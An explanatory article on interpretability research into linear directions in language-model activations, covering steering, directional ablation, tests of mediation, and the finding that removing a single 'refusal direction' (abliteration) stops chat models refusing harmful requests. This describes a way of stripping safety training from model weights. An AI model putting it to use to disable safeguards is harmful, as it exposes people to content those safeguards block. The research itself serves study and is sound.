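# Single linear directions behind trained behaviours in language models, and the side effects of removing them

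## What a direction in activation space is, and how it is removed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it first on an enormous body of writing, then more narrowly to behave as an assistant. Much of a chat model's familiar manner comes from this second round of training: it refuses dangerous requests, hedges when an answer is doubtful, and sometimes gives way when the user objects. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, want to know how the network produces such behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that erasing one direction from a chat model's internal state stops most refusals. The operation they used, directional ablation, can be written in one line of algebra, but understanding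 its effect on a model requires knowing how a language model computes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This starting vector is the token's embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a result and adds it on, so that if xᵢ is the vector for token i at the start of a layer, the layer does this:

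x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, studies a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and information stays in it until a later layer deletes it. An activation here is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. The stream is the only channel through which a transformer's parts pass information across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty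 Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Editing the stream therefore changes the input to every later part.

The architecture gives no reason to expect each number in an activation to have its own meaning, with the 17th, say, tracking politeness. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the axes are arbitrary. This is why researchers study directions, which can run at any angle to the axes. A direction is a vector r̂ of length 1. The component of an activation x along it is the dot product r̂ᵀx, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The component measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and it can be negative.

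### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions carry meaning comes from work on word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained an older type of network on 320 million words of broadcast news and found that word pairs with the same relation were separated by roughly the same offset. The step from "apple" to "apples" nearly matched the step from "car" to "cars", and King − Man + Woman gave a vector very close to Queen. On 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, this arithmetic found the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would succeed in a small fraction of 1% of cases. Still, the pattern is far from universal. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that a later set of word vectors reportedly reached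 75% on one analogy test but fell below 30% on a larger one.

If a direction represents a concept, removing the direction may remove the concept. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, did this with gender stereotypes in word vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences within ten pairs such as she/he and woman/man, extracted their main shared direction g, and split every word vector w into a part along g, equal to (w·g)g, and a remainder. For words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles, they kept only the remainder and rescaled it to length 1. Researchers now apply the same operation, without the rescaling, inside language models. Bolukbasi and colleagues also noticed a side effect of a companion step, which made pairs such as grandmother and grandfather equally close to every neutral word. It erased a useful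 distinction, because English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but don't "grandmother" one.

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word vectors to a network's internal states. It holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In the version in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept present in the input has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of these vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that the hypothesis can mean any of three things: that pairs of inputs differing only in the concept all differ along the same line, that a simple linear formula can read the concept off an activation, or that adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

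The hypothesis has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model of text and finds that training on next-token prediction by gradient descent itself favours linear representations. A model can also represent more concepts as directions than its activation space has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold more concepts if their directions are only close to perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a network can store this way may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

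The hypothesis also has clear exceptions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, so not every feature is a single direction. Lee and colleagues argue that the weaker claim, that some features are single directions, cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". They also point out that the proofs, including that of Jiang and colleagues, concern the last layer, while experimenters repeatedly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They propose stating each claim for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs.

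How accurately a feature can be read linearly from a network's activations depends on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Similar caution applies to behaviours such as refusal or hedging, because finding a direction for one behaviour in one model does not justify assuming that other behaviours or other models have one.

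### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a candidate is to compare averages. Take a set A of prompts that show the property and a contrasting set B that lack it, run the model on both, and record the activation x(t) for each prompt t at a chosen layer and token. The difference in means is

r = (1/|A|) Σ x(t) over A − (1/|B|) Σ x(t) over B

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of prompts. Whatever varies at random within both sets tends to average out, and what remains is the systematic difference between them. The method cannot tell which systematic difference the researcher had in mind. If the prompts in A are also longer, or ruder, r will partly reflect length or rudeness. Dividing r by its own length gives the unit vector r̂.

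Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. The probe computes a score wᵀx + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x plus a constant, and reports the property as present when the score passes a threshold. The weights w define the direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes in work on image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, because they take a reading at each layer without influencing the network.

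A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The measure does not depend on the threshold used to classify examples.

Training a probe and taking the difference in means can give different directions. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) illustrates this with two elongated clouds of points. The best straight cut between them classifies 82.5% of the points correctly, and a cut at right angles to it still classifies 70.5% correctly, so information about the label can lie along more than one direction. In experiments on true and false statements, *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that difference-in-means directions classified about as accurately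 as directions from trained probes and were more closely tied to the model's later output, which is the property that matters for changing behaviour.

### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

A positive α pushes towards the property and a negative α pushes away from it. *MURANO* (2026) repeats one of the truth experiments on a Llama 2 model from 2023. Adding the truth direction to the activations of false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements, and subtracting it from those of true statements closed 98%. The original figures were 85% and 97%.

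Directional ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is the component of x along r̂, a single number. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of the activation that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part. For example, if x = (2, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, the part along r̂ is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the ablated vector is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The ablated vector's component along r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

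For this particular activation, steering by −2r̂ would have given the same answer. For others it would not:

| Activation | Component along r̂ | After subtracting 2r̂ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 2.5) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. An activation with a large component keeps some of it, and one that had none ends up with a negative component, which may be a state the model seldom or never reaches by itself. Ablation subtracts whatever is there, a lot from one activation and nothing from another. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, make the practical point that the outcome of steering depends on how much of the behaviour the prompt has already evoked. (They also dispute that zero is the right level to set.)

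Ablation also removes information that a uniform shift preserves. Subtracting a fixed amount along r̂ leaves the differences between activations unchanged, so a probe that scores them by their component along r̂ still ranks them in the same order, and its AUROC stays the same. Ablation sets that component to zero in every activation, so the probe's AUROC drops to 0.5, and the model loses anything else it was using that direction to distinguish. If subtraction leaves another ability intact and ablation damages it, the ability probably depended on the variation along the direction and not on its average level.

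The length of r also matters for steering, but not for ablation. Doubling r doubles the push but leaves r̂ unchanged, and even reversing the sign of r̂ doesn't change the projection. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) therefore object to citing the success of both operations as evidence for the same direction, since the vector plays a different mathematical role in each. Ablation also relies on the ordinary dot product to define "perpendicular". Park and colleagues show that, at least at the last layer, training doesn't single out that product, because one can stretch the activation space and adjust the vectors for output words to compensate, without changing any prediction. Right angles between two directions are therefore weak evidence that the concepts behind them are independent.

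The same projection can be applied permanently to the weights, the numbers that training fixes, instead of to activations while the model runs. Each part of a layer ends by multiplying its result by a matrix W and adding the product to the residual stream. If W is replaced with W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, the product has no component along r̂ for any input. If every matrix that writes to the stream is edited this way, including the embedding matrix, the stream never has a component along r̂, because it is a sum of vectors that have none. Arditi and colleagues prove that this edit is equivalent to ablating the direction at every layer and every token, so results measured with one method also hold for the other. When the permanent edit removes the refusal direction, it is popularly called abliteration.

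## What it takes to show that a direction mediates a behaviour

Ablating a direction is simple algebra, but the result is easy to over-interpret. Arditi and colleagues made a causal claim when they wrote that a single direction mediates refusal. They meant that whatever leads the model to refuse acts through that direction, so changing the direction changes the behaviour. Papers that make such claims often treat four separate ideas as one, though each needs its own experiment.

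### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Readability: the component along the direction predicts the behaviour | Train a probe on some prompts and score it on others | Whether the model uses the direction |
| Sufficiency: adding the direction produces the behaviour | Steer the model on prompts where the behaviour is rare | Whether the behaviour normally arises this way |
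| Necessity: removing the direction stops the behaviour | Ablate it on prompts where the behaviour occurs, and ablate random directions for comparison | Whether the information behind the behaviour has gone |
| Uniqueness: no other direction does the same | Search for further directions that also control the behaviour | Whether a wider search would find one |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tests readability, sufficiency and necessity on one modest behaviour. The paper uses the term "derail" for when a model asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did this on 42 of 100 slightly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise.

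To test whether a derail could be predicted from the model's activations, Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe on it. The probe's accuracy on prompts outside its training data peaked at 0.87, where chance is 0.5. A probe can easily fit noise with 8,192 numbers per activation and only 100 examples, so Jalal-Kamali repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onwards, the real labels gave higher accuracy than every shuffled set. However, a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had never produced these responses, reached 0.72 because the prompts that led to derails were more ambiguous. More than half of the first probe's advantage over chance may therefore reflect the prompts and not the model's decision.

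To test sufficiency, the study took the difference in means from half the prompts and added it at layer 40 while the model answered the other half. The derail rate rose steadily from 0% at a strength of −12 to 40% with nothing added and 86% at +12. At the highest strength, the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer (12.1), so the 86% is better evidence that the direction can cause derailing than that it does so in ordinary conversation.

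Successful steering with a direction also does little to show that it is the one the model uses. EleutherAI's post *diff in means* proves that if a linear formula predicts a yes-or-no property better than a constant guess, its weights have a positive dot product with the difference in means. Adding the difference in means therefore raises the score of every such formula, including any that the later layers compute, which helps to explain why the method works so often.

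### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can detect information that the model does not use to produce its output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for this by erasing grammatical properties from the 2018 language model BERT and measuring how well the model still predicted words. It used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a procedure from *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear probe, projects its direction out of the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe beats chance.

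Across the six properties they studied in BERT, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model's performance fell when that property was erased. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing that property barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

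*Amnesic Probing* also introduced two controls that matter for any removal experiment. One is to remove the same number of random directions, because projecting out directions damages a network whatever they represent. For parts of speech, removing 264 random directions left accuracy at 89.7%, while removing the 264 directions found by INLP lowered it to 61.9%, so most of the fall was specific to the property. For grammatical relations between words, INLP had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. This lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but random removal lowered it to 12.3%, so the result supports a much weaker conclusion.

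The other control checks whether the erasure also removed related properties. The researchers gave back the erased property as an extra input and retrained the part of the model that predicts words. Performance recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

### The argument from ablation to necessity

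Most experimenters remove a single direction, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A direction r̂ at some layer carries a piece of information, y.
2. Ablating r̂ removes y from that layer.
3. If the model needs y there, it does worse once y has gone. If it doesn't need y, it carries on as before.
4. After the ablation, the model does worse (or carries on as before).
5. Therefore the model needs y at that layer (or doesn't).

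*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that premise 2 can fail. A simple check is to train a new probe on the ablated activations and see whether it can still find y. In a small transformer trained to track how deeply brackets nest, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. In a small Mamba, a sequence model without attention, the target was parity (whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far), and accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Across 60 runs, removing one direction changed a retrained probe's accuracy by more than 0.02 only twice.

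Jiang explains this with an example in two dimensions. Let y be 0 or 1, and suppose the layer stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). A probe needs only one copy, so let its weights be (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now gives the same score for every input, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) recovers y perfectly. The ablation doesn't show whether the model needs y, because its effect depends on which copy the later layers use. If they use the first, the model fails at its task even though y is still there. If they use the second, the model's behaviour doesn't change, however much it depends on y.

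The result in this example depends on which direction the experimenter removes. The average of h is (1, 1) when y = 1 and (0, 0) when y = 0, so the difference in means is (1, 1), and ablating it turns both activations into (0, 0), leaving no copy of y. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (the usual kind in training classifiers), if and only if every class has the same average activation. Ablating the difference in means r makes the averages equal for a yes-or-no property, because the new difference between them is r − r̂r̂ᵀr = 0. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection of this kind hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining space less.

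Jiang's objection therefore applies most strongly to directions from trained probes, and less to the difference in means, which studies of refusal and similar behaviours commonly use. Premise 2 can still fail for difference-in-means directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a nonlinear predictor can recover the property even when the class averages are equal. If one class always sits at 0 along some axis and the other is equally often at −1 and +1, the averages match, but squaring the value separates the classes perfectly. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear and could do something similar.

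The theorem also covers only the layer and the kind of prompt that the averages came from. Experimenters usually take the direction from one layer and ablate it at every layer. The classes may differ along other directions at the other layers, and edits at earlier layers change the activations that reach the layer the direction came from.

### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang uses INLP to find multiple directions rather than ablating a single one, removes them all while the model runs, and compares the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same dimension. The damage is measured as relative accuracy loss, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the model's original margin over chance, so a loss of 1 means accuracy has fallen to chance.

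In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, removing a single probe direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on average at any layer, with a wide spread between runs. Removing the INLP subspace lowered the model's relative accuracy by 0.71. In Mamba-130M, where removing single directions had done no clear damage, removing the INLP subspace lowered relative accuracy by 0.89. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 0.024 in Pythia and 0.013 in Mamba.

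Most of Jiang's experiments used four-layer networks with fewer than a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The main tasks were formal problems with exact answers, unlike hedging or refusing. Results varied considerably between the four runs of each model. Erasure was usually incomplete in the two pretrained models, where a newly trained probe's performance fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before the procedure reached its limit of 256 directions.

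The losses may also overstate how much the models depended on parity itself. Parity is a yes-or-no property, so by the *LEACE* theorem, removing a single well-chosen direction should hide it from linear predictors. A subspace with up to 256 directions probably also contains much that merely correlates with parity. A comparison with random subspaces can't rule this out, because random directions aren't chosen to capture those correlates. Giving parity back to the models after the removal, as Elazar and colleagues did with the property they removed, would be a better test.

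In one run on a four-layer Mamba, removing 23 directions reduced a newly trained parity probe's score to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Its performance evidently did not depend on parity being linearly readable at that layer. The model may have encoded parity nonlinearly there or computed it by another route.

A weaker version of the argument holds for behaviours. People ablate a refusal direction mainly to learn whether the model uses it to refuse, which can be true even if some information about the request's harmfulness remains after ablation. A large drop in the behaviour that ablating random directions doesn't reproduce is good evidence that the model relies on the direction, but not that the underlying information is gone.

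We can conclude even less from a drop near zero. The model may be using another copy, as in the (y, y) example, or its activations may barely vary along the chosen direction, so that ablation removes almost nothing. Jiang found that the pretrained Mamba's activations on parity varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% drop from ablating it was uninformative.

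### Interventions that work through an unused pathway

A large effect can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe interventions that change the output as intended by way of a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. They studied activation patching, which takes an activation's component along a unit vector v and replaces it with the component from a run on a different input:

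x′ = x + (vᵀx_other − vᵀx)v

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. Only the third value contributes to the output. The first is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although it would affect the output if it changed.

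The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected value with the dormant one. If the input is 1 and the other run had an input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and patching along v gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the input, even though it left the value that normally carries the signal unchanged. The two runs differ in the disconnected value, and the patch converts that difference into activity in the dormant one.

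Makelov and colleagues note that ablation has the same problem. Removing the component along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. An experimenter who saw only this result would conclude that the network depends on v.

The problem also arises in a real model, GPT-2 Small. The authors gave it unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction inside one MLP layer so that patching it would swap the answer. Patching it closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' scores, but only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output. Patching the layer's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. If the direction had carried the signal, patching the entire activation, which includes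 that direction, should have worked about as well as patching the direction alone.

A direction from the residual stream passed both checks. Patching it more than closed the gap (140.7%), putting the wrong name ahead on average. The effect remained large without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read (127.5%), and patching the whole activation also had a large effect (123.6%). Makelov and colleagues argue that residual stream directions are less prone to the illusion because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through the stream and cannot bypass the edit. The illusion is still a concern for refusal directions, but a smaller one, because they come from the residual stream and researchers usually find them by averaging instead of by optimising for an effect.

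In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across units. They also show that a faithful direction can fail the test. In the copying network, the third value carries the signal, but removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector keeps only 20% of the effect. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, however, patching with it swaps the output completely.

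Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP patch flipped the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself. The toy network shows that patching can mislead researchers, but how often it does so in practice is less clear.

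### Mediation in degrees

Necessity is a matter of degree, because ablation usually removes only part of a behaviour. Jalal-Kamali ablated the derail direction at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3, taking the direction from one half of the prompts and testing on the other, then swapping the halves. Derails fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derails, even though it changed the wording of most answers.

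In total, derails fell from 44 to 14, so a little under a third remained. Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most, but not all, of the behaviour. The rest may depend on other directions, or the 50 prompts may have given an imprecise estimate of the right one. Steering with a strength of −12 had eliminated derails, but steering that strongly can suppress a behaviour that doesn't normally depend on the direction.

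The study also illustrates that a direction can be stable without being the only one that detects a behaviour. The difference in means was the most repeatable method, and its directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). An alternative method separated derails from answers about equally well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29.

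Mediation can also be nearly complete. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its next answer, using 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The pressure here comes from the model's own earlier words, whereas in capitulation it comes from the user. A typical pair was "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong fixed the first answer as Yes or No and measured how much the choice shifted the log-odds of Yes on the second question. For each layer of a model, Armstrong then computed one direction by averaging the difference between the activations at the two answer tokens over many questions.

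Ablating that direction across a band of layers left an average of about 0.06 of the carry-over in the 19 instruction-tuned models, while ablating a random direction left about 1.00. The ablation set the component along the direction to its average on ordinary text instead of to zero. No model kept more than 0.17, even after Armstrong sorted the questions by how confident the model was. The result depends heavily on where the direction is ablated. Ablating it only at the answer token, in a single layer, left between 0.16 and 0.88, partly because later tokens had already picked up the information.

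The same direction can also have opposite effects, depending on what the later layers do with it. In one version of Qwen3-4B, pushing towards Yes along the direction moved the second answer towards No for 96% of questions. A first Yes made a second Yes more likely for 12% of pairs when the prompt cast this model as a survey respondent, and for 81% under a helpful-assistant prompt. Researchers therefore have to test a direction's effect on the specific model and prompts they are studying, even when its geometry is stable.

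Random directions are a necessary control but a lenient one, since most directions in a large space have little to do with any given behaviour. Jiang also tried random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and these too did almost no damage. In other experiments, removing random directions had large effects. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models with artificial lesions that make their language resemble that of people with disorders such as aphasia. Removing a lesion's own direction could undo the lesion. In one set of aphasia cases, however, this was weak evidence of mediation, because removing a random direction also undid the lesion 22 times out of 27, and removing the lesion's own direction damaged the answers of intact models.

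Checking what else changes is therefore part of testing mediation. Armstrong asked each question on its own, with no earlier answer to carry over, and found that the ablation still changed some responses. In Gemma-2-27B it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of 15. With the first token of each text left unedited, the ablation raised perplexity by only 10% and still removed the carry-over. Even so, Qwen3-4B kept the same answer to only 66% of the single questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 60%. In those two models, the direction that links one answer to the next also carries part of a general leaning towards Yes or No.

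## The evidence that refusal depends on one direction

The claim that refusal depends on one direction comes from a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues on 13 open-weight chat models. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. All of them are now far behind current systems, so later replications matter as much as the original result.

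### Choosing one direction per model

For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared the average activations on 128 harmful requests, such as for help with phishing or burglary, and 128 harmless ones, such as for a Memorial Day speech. They recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the model's reply, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. They calculated the difference in means for every combination of layer and template token, which gave many candidate directions for each model.

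They chose among these using a smaller set of new prompts and three criteria. Removing the direction had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They measured that last change with KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

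The first two criteria select for a direction that is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The experiment therefore shows that at least one difference between harmful and harmless requests controls refusal, not that every one does. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that their method of extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best. The final tests used prompts that weren't used to select the direction, so the effect generalises beyond the selection examples.

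### Removing the direction

The main test used 100 harmful instructions covering ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud and harassment. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, and ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals across the 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers scored as refusals fell from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

Under the first score, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", anywhere in the text. This can misclassify both harmless and harmful answers. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that it is round. That answer contained no stock phrase, so it did not count as a refusal, though it was hardly harmful. An edited Qwen 72B began one answer with a standard refusal and then gave the harmful material, but the answer still counted as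 a refusal.

The second score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful text. It handles both of those cases correctly, but it can't distinguish a refusal from an attempt to comply that produced nothing dangerous. The two scores together imply that at least 14 of Llama 3 8B's 100 answers contained neither a stock refusal nor anything the classifier judged unsafe, so the model was not complying 99% of the time, even though it had almost stopped refusing.

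General damage to the model probably did not cause the drop in refusals, because the edited Llama 3 8B answered a sample of harmless requests almost exactly as before. The edit also probably did not block the words used in refusals, since the model still repeated a sentence of refusal when asked. Together with similar results in 13 models, this is strong evidence that refusing plainly harmful requests normally requires the direction.

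Subtracting the vector stopped refusals about as well as ablating the direction, but it worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text more than ablation did. Arditi and colleagues measured this with the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. On answers that the unedited Llama 3 8B had given to harmless requests, ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. Subtraction pushes harmless activations outside their normal range.

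### Adding the direction

The other half of the experiment used 100 harmless instructions. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse requests they normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, which it called illegal and unethical.

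This is better evidence of sufficiency than steering at an arbitrary strength. At the layer and token where the researchers measured it, adding the difference in means once moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one. The push is therefore no larger than a difference that real prompts produce. (They added it at every token, however, which real prompts would not do.)

The effect was much weaker in some models. When selecting the vector for each model, Arditi and colleagues estimated the log-odds that the model's first token would begin a refusal, where 0 means an even chance. With the vector added, the average on harmless prompts was 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, or odds of about 2,000 to 1, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, just above even.

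### Refusals that survive the removal

Developers often place a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. On a second test of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one. For the edited Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The edited Qwen 7B complied with roughly three quarters of the requests with or without a system prompt.

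Qwen 7B still complied with 75.5% of requests when given Llama 2's system prompt, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the contrast. When Arditi and colleagues also tried 12 different system prompts, compliance averaged 30.0% in Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 percentage points) and 76.7% in Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). They suggest that Llama 2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general.

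The edit removes the direction from every layer and token, so any refusals that remain must depend on something else. In Llama 2, the direction appears necessary for most of the refusals the model produces by default, but much less necessary when a prompt explicitly asks the model to be careful.

### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, but acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. The yoga answer seems to favour "danger", but a model that had learned to justify its refusals by mentioning harm might give the same answer once it started refusing.

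*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Zhao and colleagues explain in a LessWrong post that they separated the two using harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the chat template they grouped by whether the model refused. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from template tokens, so those directions probably have more to do with refusal than with harm.

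Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction carries a fairly shallow signal to refuse and doesn't reverse the model's judgement of harm.

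A commenter objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that they named the direction mainly for its function, which is to promote words that express refusal in context. This makes the test less informative about the model's judgement, because if the direction promotes the word "No", the model would output "No" even if its assessment of harm had changed. The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects.

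*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also links the direction to the opening words of a refusal. Converting the direction into scores for output words gave "Regret" and "Alas" in a small Gemma model. Intervening on the direction made every answer in Gemma and Qwen3 begin like a refusal. However, these directions come from late in the network, where activations are already close to the choice of the next word, and Arditi and colleagues excluded such directions.

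Refusal may also depend on different things in different models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended on harm in two of them, though the evidence for one was only correlational. In a third it depended on broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a harm direction at first appeared to reverse 23% of its judgements, but it reversed none in a repeat at matched strength with a random direction for comparison.

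### Replications on newer models

The finding holds up well in conventional chat models released after the original experiment. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 on harmful requests in 14 languages. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts increased compliance in every language, so the direction is evidently not tied to English phrasing. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also increased compliance across languages, typically to around 90% or more.

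Refusal directions do not always transfer between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the tests to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages in which the model's safety training was at least partly effective worked broadly across languages. Directions from languages in which it mostly failed did not reliably control refusal in any language. This makes sense, because a difference in means can hardly isolate refusal if the model seldom refuses.

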